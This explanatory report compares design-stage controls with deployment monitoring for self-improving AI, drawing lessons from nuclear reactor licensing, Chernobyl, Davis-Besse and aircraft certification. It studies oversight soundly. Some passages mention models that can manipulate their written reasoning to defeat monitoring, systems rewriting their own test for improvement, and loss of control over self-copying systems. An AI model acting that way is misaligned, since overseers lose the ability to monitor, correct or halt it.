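# Regulating self-improving AI: controls on design and building versus monitoring after deployment

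## What self-improving AI is, and when the law can step in

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build one that is better still. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and early computer scientist, described the extreme case in the mid-1960s. He argued that once people had built a machine smarter than themselves, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For about fifty years, mostly theorists discussed the idea. Legislators have now taken it up because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use their existing models to do much of the work of building new ones.

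Governments can regulate self-improving AI in two broad ways. A design-stage control limits what a company may design, train or use to build other systems. It applies before any harm occurs and usually before release. Deployment monitoring does not restrict how a system is built, but requires the company to watch the system once it is in use, report what goes wrong and correct it. Governments have used both approaches in older industries with dangerous products, usually together. Choosing between them for AI is hard, partly because people use "self-improvement" for things that have little in common.

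### Three activities under one name

The mildest form of self-improvement is a model tuning its own outputs or tools. A model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, or an agent (a model running in a loop with tools and memory) rewrites the scripts and prompts around it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 recent papers and called this bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed, external test such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. The improvement tends to level off. Without an outside test, it often fails altogether, and models asked to correct their own reasoning unaided sometimes make it worse. Companies use bounded self-refinement every day, and a statute that banned "self-improving AI" without defining the term would cover a coding assistant that fixes its own bug.

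Automated AI research is a broader category, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and decisions that go into developing new AI systems, while people still choose the direction. Most of what happens inside frontier developers in late 2026 falls into this category. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject in July 2025 with researchers from the companies, government and academia. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants saw the early stages of Good's loop, while others saw something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

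In the closed loop, AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for this and states that it has not happened yet. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that if it does happen, each version of the company's model Claude could build the next. Asking who validates each improvement helps distinguish the closed loop from automated research. In some of the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a person reviews every change. In most, an automatic signal approves changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes. Chen and colleagues worry most about a system that also rewrites the test for improvement, so that its standard for "better" drifts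 as the system changes.

Automated research turns into the closed loop gradually, which makes laws hard to draft. A laboratory where people weigh each proposed experiment could have the same written procedures as one where they approve proposals in bulk. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders can learn about the most advanced practice only from what the companies choose to publish.

### How far automation has gone

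Code is the easiest output to count. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

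A more ambitious measure tries to show who leads the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the 26% depends on what they classified as leading. The paper also includes measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure for the technology press in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

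According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the highest-spending tenth were spending more than $7,000. People still directed the agents' work. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what researchers delegated. The company says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

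Outside the companies, the usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. The last increase was eightfold, or three doublings in twelve months. This matches the four-month doubling time that Anthropic gives for the recent trend, compared with seven months for the earlier trend. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what the test could measure.

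AI models are very good at running experiments and often spot a wrong turn, but they do not yet match good human judgment about research direction. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step. A judge model preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

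### Has progress itself sped up?

More code and more experiments do not necessarily make AI improve faster. The best evidence on whether they do comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's benchmark results, computing and staffing data, and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change, and it tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.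 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the details.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

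In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

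Sceptics have several good points, including Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed-up of the whole. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, while everything else stays as slow as before. Ten hours of work then take about five hours and forty minutes, a speed-up of less than 1.8 times. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the same eightfold figure to conclude that researchers' effective output must have more than doubled, on standard economic assumptions and if each line of code is as good and no wordier than before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

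Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic had relied on an earlier survey in a February risk report, and METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

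Even a true fourfold gain in output per person would not make progress four times faster, because experiments also need chips. How much faster is in dispute. Anthropic argued that doubling overall progress through gains in output per person would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour running about five times as fast would probably be enough to double progress. The two sides use similar figures but disagree about how research works. Toner and colleagues had warned of this kind of disagreement, which new data may fail to settle because experts start from different assumptions.

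*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found some marketing in Anthropic's account along with a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic's pitch to investors in November 2026 gives some support to the suspicion of marketing. Willison (2026) transcribed a passage in which co-founder Tom Brown says that Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days, work that used to take dozens of engineers months. Brown then presented self-improvement as a competitive advantage. Despite this commercial interest, METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up on tasks with clear answers is still the best available guess, though how far it extends to messier work is much less certain.

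### The feedback condition

A speed-up is not yet an explosion. What separates them is whether each gain produces a next gain as large as itself.

Suppose a first improvement adds 10 units of research capability, and each gain produces another R times as large in the next round. If R is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20. If R is 0.9, they add up to 100. For any R below 1, the total is 10 / (1 − R), which grows without bound as R approaches 1. If R is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, so their sum grows without limit.

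| R | Sum after 3 rounds | Sum after 10 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | no limit |

The column for three rounds matters most to a regulator. By then, a process that will level off at 100 has reached 27, and one that will never level off has reached 33, a gap well within any benchmark's margin of error.

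Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences defines R as χa/σ in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). In this formula, *a* is the boost that a more capable model would give to later research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the part of that boost that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. As an invented example, if *a* is 2, σ is 1 and χ is 0.4, then R is 0.8 and gains die away. If the company clears its review backlog and χ rises to 0.6, R becomes 1.2 and passes the threshold of 1, even though the model is no more capable than before.

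In the basic version of the model, more chips or more staff speed up progress without changing R, because they scale the feedback and the damping equally. A cap on computing power would therefore slow the process without bringing it back below the threshold, unless the cap were tight enough to leave too little for the experiments that χ depends on. A rule requiring people to sign off on changes acts on χ directly, but only while they approve changes slowly or selectively, since χ can be high even in a laboratory with many people if they approve changes efficiently.

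Gains can also spread between competitors, because laboratories copy one another, hire one another's staff and use the same tools. If two companies each have an internal R of 0.6 and each also picks up half of the other's gains, their combined R is 1.1, enough for a runaway even though neither would run away alone. Burtsev proves the general version of this result, which suggests that inspectors who clear every company individually could still miss a runaway across the industry.

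R can also fall in this model. As a line of research nears exhaustion, σ rises, which lowers R and ends the amplification until somebody finds a new approach. "No limit" in the table therefore applies only while R stays at 1 or above.

R could be above or below 1 today. Burtsev offers no estimate for current systems and describes the paper's scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. Existing benchmarks measure pieces of the loop, such as how well agents run experiments, but not how much one improvement raises the productivity of the next round. The pace of progress alone doesn't settle the question, because heavy spending can produce fast progress with R well under 1, and a process that has just passed 1 may look ordinary at first. Two observations point in opposite directions, though neither comes close to a measurement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards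 Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, which suggests that σ is not yet large. The pile-up in code review at Anthropic suggests that χ is well short of 1.

### Where in a model's life a regulator could act

A frontier model begins as a set of design choices about its architecture, data and training methods, which researchers test in small experiments. The company then trains the model, first by pretraining it on huge amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses the model itself, whether or not the public ever gets access. The company may then release the model to customers and later update it with further training, new tools or new instructions.

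A regulator can examine different things at each stage. At the design stage, there is little to examine beyond research plans and budgets. Training uses a great deal of compute, which inspectors can measure, and laws usually define frontier developers by how much they use. But compute becomes less informative about a model's capability as training methods improve. In Brown's example from the investor video, a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets a company use 25 units of compute to train a model that used to need 100. A legal threshold of 50 units would cover the old model but not the new one, although the two are equally capable.

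Measuring the model directly also leaves gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a newly pretrained model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that the score does not reflect reinforcement learning. Models learn to write code and solve scientific problems during that stage, and those skills matter most for building a successor.

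Product law has traditionally applied at release, which is late for self-improving AI. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. If a company finishes training version A in January, starts using it in-house to build version B in February and releases A in April, an official who examines A at release sees it only after it has spent two months building B.

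When a company uses one AI system, A, to design another, B, the two approaches to regulation overlap. A law requiring the company to log and review everything A does in-house would monitor A's deployment and also control B's design, because A's in-house work is B's design. Likewise, a ban on using A for AI research, of the kind contemplated in some bills, would regulate B's development by restricting how the company deploys A. If a statute assigned design to one agency and deployment to another, either both agencies would have a claim to the same server logs or neither would.

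Rules aimed at a single model can also shift work to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers used other models instead, which OpenAI calculates offset about 85% of the decline. The restriction served its purpose but barely slowed the laboratory.

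Much of monitoring relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports Pachocki's warning that this is becoming less dependable, because advanced models can manipulate that text and can finish some complex tasks without producing any. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies share safety standards. If his warning is right, deployment monitoring becomes less effective as models become more capable. Outsiders are in an even worse position to monitor this work. Toner and colleagues describe public knowledge of automated research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. They say that a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company.

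### When the review takes longer than the generation

Suppose a regulator has 90 days to review each new model, and the company keeps building in the meantime. If each generation takes four months to develop, the review ends roughly three-quarters of the way through the next one, while there is still time to act on the findings. If each generation takes a week, the company will have replaced the model about a dozen times by the time the regulator signs off on it.

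A ninety-day review is not especially slow. METR's small team took eleven weeks to look at a single company, even with unusual access. Weekly generations are hypothetical for now, but the delay between an improvement and its return in a successor also matters a great deal in Burtsev's model. Once R is above 1, that delay limits how fast gains can compound, however much a company spends. With R at 1.5, a gain needs nearly seven months to double if the delay is four months, but could double in about twelve days if the delay is one week.

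The law could make the company wait for approval of each new generation. If a generation takes four months, a 90-day wait makes each cycle about 1.7 times as long, which a company might reluctantly accept. If a generation takes a week, the same wait makes the cycle nearly 14 times as long. Companies would therefore be most tempted to evade approval, or to relabel a new generation as a minor update that needs none, when generations come fastest, which is also when approval matters most. Continuous inspection from inside the company avoids this delay, but an inspector has to understand a week's changes within the week, probably with the help of AI systems whose own reliability also needs checking.

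### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Lawyers and economists faced a version of this choice long before AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when society should set safety rules in advance and when it should let people act freely and pay for the harm they cause. His answer depended on four considerations that can reasonably be applied to any system of control, from reactor licensing to a limit on compute.

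If a company understands its own hazards and the cost of avoiding them better than officials do, the threat of paying damages will lead it to take sensible precautions, while a rule written by less informed officials may demand too much or too little. Frontier developers know more than any government about what their models do in-house, but they don't claim to understand the hazard itself that well. OpenAI states that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement. This weakens the usual argument for leaving the decision with the company, although officials lack that knowledge too.

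Liability works badly when the worst-case damage exceeds a company's assets. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the firm can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay $100,000 and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Frontier developers are rich, but some harms, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself and attack infrastructure, could exceed any company's assets, and in the most extreme cases no court would be left to enforce a judgment.

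A developer may escape suit if victims are scattered, the harm takes years to appear, or nobody can prove where it came from. Self-improvement makes proof harder with each generation. If a flaw starts in version A, which writes training code for B, which generates data for C, a plaintiff injured by C has to trace the fault through two earlier systems that the public may never have seen. The main evidence would be records from internal deployment, which the defendant holds.

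Administrative costs usually favour liability over rules. Courts spend money only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to pay inspectors whether or not anything goes wrong, and companies bear the cost of waiting. Differences in knowledge also often favour liability, but limited assets and the chance of escaping suit favour rules. Shavell concluded that most serious risks call for both liability and rules.

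Deployment monitoring needs a regulator with staff and powers, as prior rules do, but like liability it relies mainly on evidence from things that have already gone wrong. It suits hazards that cause small failures before large ones. Reactor operators, aircraft makers and pathogen laboratories differ widely in how much warning of that kind they get.

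## Nuclear reactors: approving the design before anything is built

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, approves a reactor's design before anyone builds it and keeps inspectors at the plant for as long as the plant runs. It has to deal with faults that develop over years as well as faults that develop in seconds.

### From drawings to fuel

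The burden of proving safety is on the company. Under the older licensing route, Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company first applies for a construction permit. It submits a preliminary design, data on the site and an analysis of how the plant would respond to hypothetical accidents. NRC staff review the application, and so does an independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A licensing board then holds a public hearing, even if nobody objects. The permit allows only construction, so the company needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. According to Third Way, a Washington think tank, 98% of operating American plants were licensed under Part 50.

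Under the older licensing route, a company could finish a plant and still fail to get permission to run it. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which settles most questions earlier. A manufacturer can get a standard design certified for 15 years without naming a site. A utility can then cite that design in an application for a combined licence, which covers construction and, subject to conditions, operation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that opponents cannot reopen design questions settled at certification. The agency can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified or if public safety requires the change.

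| Route | What the company must show before construction | What it must show before loading fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | A preliminary design, a suitable site and an analysis of possible accidents | The final design, with operating and emergency procedures |
| Part 52 | Essentially everything an operating licence requires | That the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in its licence |

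Both routes draw on the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a list of required properties that the NRC inherited from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in the 1970s. Most of the criteria cover engineering matters such as cooling, containment and backup power, but Criterion 11 covers the physics of the core.

### Criterion 11 and the chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power stays level when k is 1 and grows when k is above 1, much as research gains grow in the AI feedback model when R is above 1.

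More than 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the moment of fission, and in a water-cooled reactor a prompt generation lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If k rose to 1.001, power would grow in one second by a factor of 1.001 to the power of 10,000, or about 22,000, which is too fast for any operator or motor to respond.

Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive late. Fragments of the split atoms release them as they decay, after about 13 seconds on average. With these delayed neutrons included, the average generation lasts about 0.085 seconds (0.0065 × 13, plus a tiny contribution from the prompt neutrons). A second then holds only about twelve generations, and 1.001 to the power of 12 is 1.012, so power rises by 1% to 2% a second. (If k changes suddenly, there is also a quick initial jump of nearly a fifth, which this average leaves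 out.)

Delayed neutrons slow the growth enough to control only while k exceeds 1 by less than about 0.0065, a margin called the delayed fraction. Above that, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and it becomes too fast for anyone to react.

Criterion 11 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a core whose own prompt feedback tends to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. Reactivity measures how far k is above or below 1. In an American water-cooled reactor, this feedback works in two ways. As the fuel heats up, its uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons, almost instantly. As the water heats up and boils, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons down, and slow neutrons cause most of the fissions. Both effects lower k without any sensor, pump or person. Engineers can calculate the size of both effects from the design, then measure them at low power before the plant runs at full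 power.

The criterion covers only one kind of accident. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the chain reaction stopped as intended, but part of the core melted because the fragments of split atoms in the fuel kept giving off heat.

### Chernobyl

In the RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, boiling of the cooling water could increase the power. The reactors used graphite to slow neutrons down and water to carry heat away. The water also absorbed neutrons, so when it boiled, more neutrons survived, the power rose and more water boiled. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that in a core at its normal stage of refuelling, losing all the water would have added four to five times the reactivity needed to put the chain reaction beyond control.

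The Soviet Union had a rule similar to Criterion 11. If a reactor's feedback could become positive, its designers had to prove explicitly that it would still be safe. They also had to list every departure from the safety rules and get each one authorised. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, found neither the proof nor the list. Until 1984, a division of the ministry in charge of designing the reactor was responsible for authorising departures.

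The designers had also wrongly calculated that a reactor losing its water would shut itself down after a brief rise in power. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that its power would rise uncontrollably. Soviet computer codes were poor, and the three-dimensional models needed for such a large core became available only shortly before the accident. But measurements at the Leningrad plant from 1973 onwards had already shown that losing water had a strong tendency to raise power. More highly enriched fuel and better automatic controls followed, but as the new fuel burned, the effect returned to nearly its earlier level.

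On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine, as it slowed down, could keep powering the plant's pumps. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat, but its output had collapsed and they could raise it only to 200, even after pulling out almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons. When the test began, four of the eight pumps slowed, the water boiled more and reactivity rose. The operators triggered an emergency shutdown, which inserted the rods from the top. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and this graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which at first raised reactivity there. Later research found that with only about seven rods' worth of absorption left in the core, an emergency shutdown would have added reactivity for its first eight seconds. The IAEA advisers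 are not certain what started the power surge, but they think the rods were probably decisive.

Soviet officials at first put almost all the blame on the operators, who had broken a rule requiring at least 15 control rods' worth of absorption to stay in the core. But the computer that calculated this margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and no alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. Operators thought the rule existed to keep power even across the core. The plant's deputy chief engineer wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation contained no warning that a low margin could make the shutdown system speed up the reaction instead of stopping it. No rule forbade running at 200 megawatts, although Soviet experts told the IAEA in 1986 that one did.

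Obeying the 15-rod rule would not have made the reactor safe. With a 15-rod margin, an emergency shutdown removed less than one delayed neutron fraction of reactivity in its first six seconds, while boiling could add four or five. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. An operating rule could reduce the chance of reaching this state, but it could not make the rods fall faster or turn the feedback negative. The IAEA advisers still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition.

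The Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* gives the Soviet count at the time of the report as 31 people dead and 135,000 evacuated. The Soviet Union then modified its remaining RBMK reactors. Engineers added fixed absorbers, increased the fuel's enrichment, redesigned the control rods and installed a shutdown system that acts in under 2.5 seconds. A new rule also barred operators from running the reactors steadily below 700 megawatts.

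### Inspectors on site, and the hole at Davis-Besse

A review of drawings cannot catch corrosion or careless maintenance twenty years later, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also monitors operating plants. It stations resident inspectors at each one. Operators must report serious events to the agency within hours and follow up in writing, usually within two months. If an event at one plant suggests a danger at others, the NRC can send their operators a bulletin asking what they are doing about it.

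This system produced a timely warning in 2001. Inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, which could cause a tube to snap off. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of the following March. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised by letting it run until mid-February.

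In March 2002 workers repairing cracked tubes in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole the size of a pineapple. They found it by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten through six inches of carbon steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water, and it had started to bulge.

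NRC inspectors already knew that boric acid had built up on the lid and clogged air monitors, but they did not realise what this meant and did not fully report it. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. According to GAO's consultants, the agency underestimated the risk of waiting. Even its own estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. It also had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so staff used guidance written for licence amendments.

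According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the NRC's own Inspector General concluded that concern for FirstEnergy's finances had largely caused the delay. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of that report. Their reply, *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), called four of its five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The agency rarely used its strongest power, which was to order an operating plant to shut down. It had done so once in 28 years, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

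Davis-Besse avoided disaster because the corrosion was slow and the lining held. Monitoring could have caught the corrosion at several points over those years. At Chernobyl, the feedback left no time for that once the surge began, but there had been earlier warnings. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had pointed to the feedback problem, and tests in 1983, including some at Chernobyl's Unit 4, had revealed the fault in the rods. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Monitoring can also help with a fast hazard, but only if someone redesigns the machine after the first small failure.

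### What approval cost NuScale

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied in December 2016 to certify a small reactor that cools its core by natural circulation, without pumps. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The NRC formally certified the design in January 2023, six years after the application. Fortune (2023) reported that it was only the seventh design cleared in the United States.

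In a company announcement on Business Wire, NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour, or about 1,000 working years, preparing its application. The first phase of the NRC's review took another 115,000 hours. The application was 12,000 pages long, and NuScale provided 2 million more pages for the agency's auditors. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million of federal funding since 2014.

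Part of this cost came from applying too early. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) records that NuScale applied before it had finished designing its piping or testing a new emergency cooling valve. Tests during the review led NuScale to change the valve system repeatedly. The NRC staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues. In one, emergency cooling might have shifted the neutron-absorbing boron around the reactor and allowed a shut-down core to restart its chain reaction. Fixing a problem like that on paper is far cheaper than fixing it in a finished plant.

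NuScale complained that the regulatory burden grew from one applicant to the next, whether or not each new demand made reactors safer, and asked for a formal appeals process. The staff refused, saying that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners. But they admitted that reviewers in separate branches had not always known how much their part mattered to overall risk, and had sometimes spent more effort on it than it deserved.

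The approval process for NuScale's next design was faster, but not smooth. In 2022 the NRC sent the company 99 significant observations on its draft documents, according to IEER (2023), a research group critical of the project. The NRC approved the design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. Anyone who wants to build it still needs a permit or licence for the plant itself, which can take 30 months or longer to get, according to Utility Dive.

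### Did strict licensing hold nuclear power back?

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to take no more than 18 months to decide applications for new reactors. According to the order's preamble, 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) argues that the agency should weigh safety against the benefits of nuclear energy to the economy and national security. This argument has some merit, because the public blames a regulator for an accident at a reactor it approved, but hardly ever for the pollution from a coal plant that ran because the regulator delayed a reactor.

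In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a licensing route for reactors of any type. Officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less, and it might halve application costs (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a further 553-page proposal in July. In October the agency set target dates for contested hearings, about a year for most and six months for the simplest. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that such hearings often took years. They will now run alongside the staff's technical review instead of waiting for it to end.

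Another October rule lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors if they identify any differences that could affect safety. In November the NRC narrowed its independent advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

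The NRC says that applicants must still meet the same safety standards. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), some senators counted 27 rulemakings, alongside a revision of how the agency oversees running plants, and questioned whether it had studied their combined effect on safety. If the NRC weakens both its reviews and its monitoring, a fault that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

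Defenders of licensing reply that approval was often not the obstacle. By 2022 the NRC had completed its review of combined licences for 14 new reactors, but only the two at Vogtle in Georgia have gone into operation. The owners of two others, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned them half-built in 2017 after costs soared. NuScale's first planned plant, in Idaho, was cancelled in 2023 over the price of its power, ten months after the company got its certificate. These cases make it hard to believe that faster approval alone would have produced many more reactors, though they don't show that licensing was cheap, and they leave out companies that never applied because of the expense.

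### Could AI have a Criterion 11?

The comparison with self-improving AI works best on timing. Training runs and human review slow each round of improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction, and this gives people time to step in. A company that automates both could lose that time without deciding to.

Nobody knows how to write an equivalent of Criterion 11 for AI. A regulator would have to name a property of the model or its training that slows further gains when gains speed up, and developers would have to calculate its strength from the design and confirm it in a small, safe test. Companies can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they learn most of what it can do, and how it will behave, by training and testing it. A rule requiring people to approve each change to a model is useful, but it resembles Chernobyl's 15-rod limit more than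 Criterion 11, because it works only while people understand the danger and have time to obey.

Demanding reactor-style proof today would in effect ban frontier models, but accepting less might lead to a safety report like Chernobyl's, which listed no departures from the rules because nobody had looked for them properly. Reactor physics was not fully predictable at first either, and Soviet designers were still getting it wrong decades into the nuclear age. AI may become more predictable, but its methods also change quickly, and design rules do not transfer easily from one type of design to another. A study published by the NRC found that only slightly more than half of the General Design Criteria could apply to reactors that don't use ordinary water. Speed is also a problem. If the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, it would double ten times during a review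 as long as NuScale's.

Licensing may suit the buildings and procedures around a model better than the model itself. A regulator could require a developer to prove, before a large training run, that it can halt every copy of its agents, cut off their access to the training code and restore an earlier version. Engineers can test all three abilities in advance. The tests would need to cover the conditions in which a shutdown is most likely to fail, which the tests of the control rods at Chernobyl did not.

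## Aircraft: certification by delegates, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, much as the NRC approves a reactor before anyone builds it. But the FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, and a manufacturer can rely on an old approval when it introduces a new version of an aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in May 2017. Within two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

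### Three approvals

An American airliner needs three certificates.

| Certificate | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | The FAA approved the first MAX model, the 737-8, in March 2017 |
| Production certificate | The factory and its quality checks | The FAA added the 737 to the certificate for Boeing's Everett factory in 2026 |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | Every 737 needs its own before delivery |

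To get a type certificate, a manufacturer agrees with the FAA which rules apply, then shows through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights that the design meets each one. The rules get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may be able to cause such a failure. The standard a design must meet therefore depends on how the manufacturer classifies each failure.

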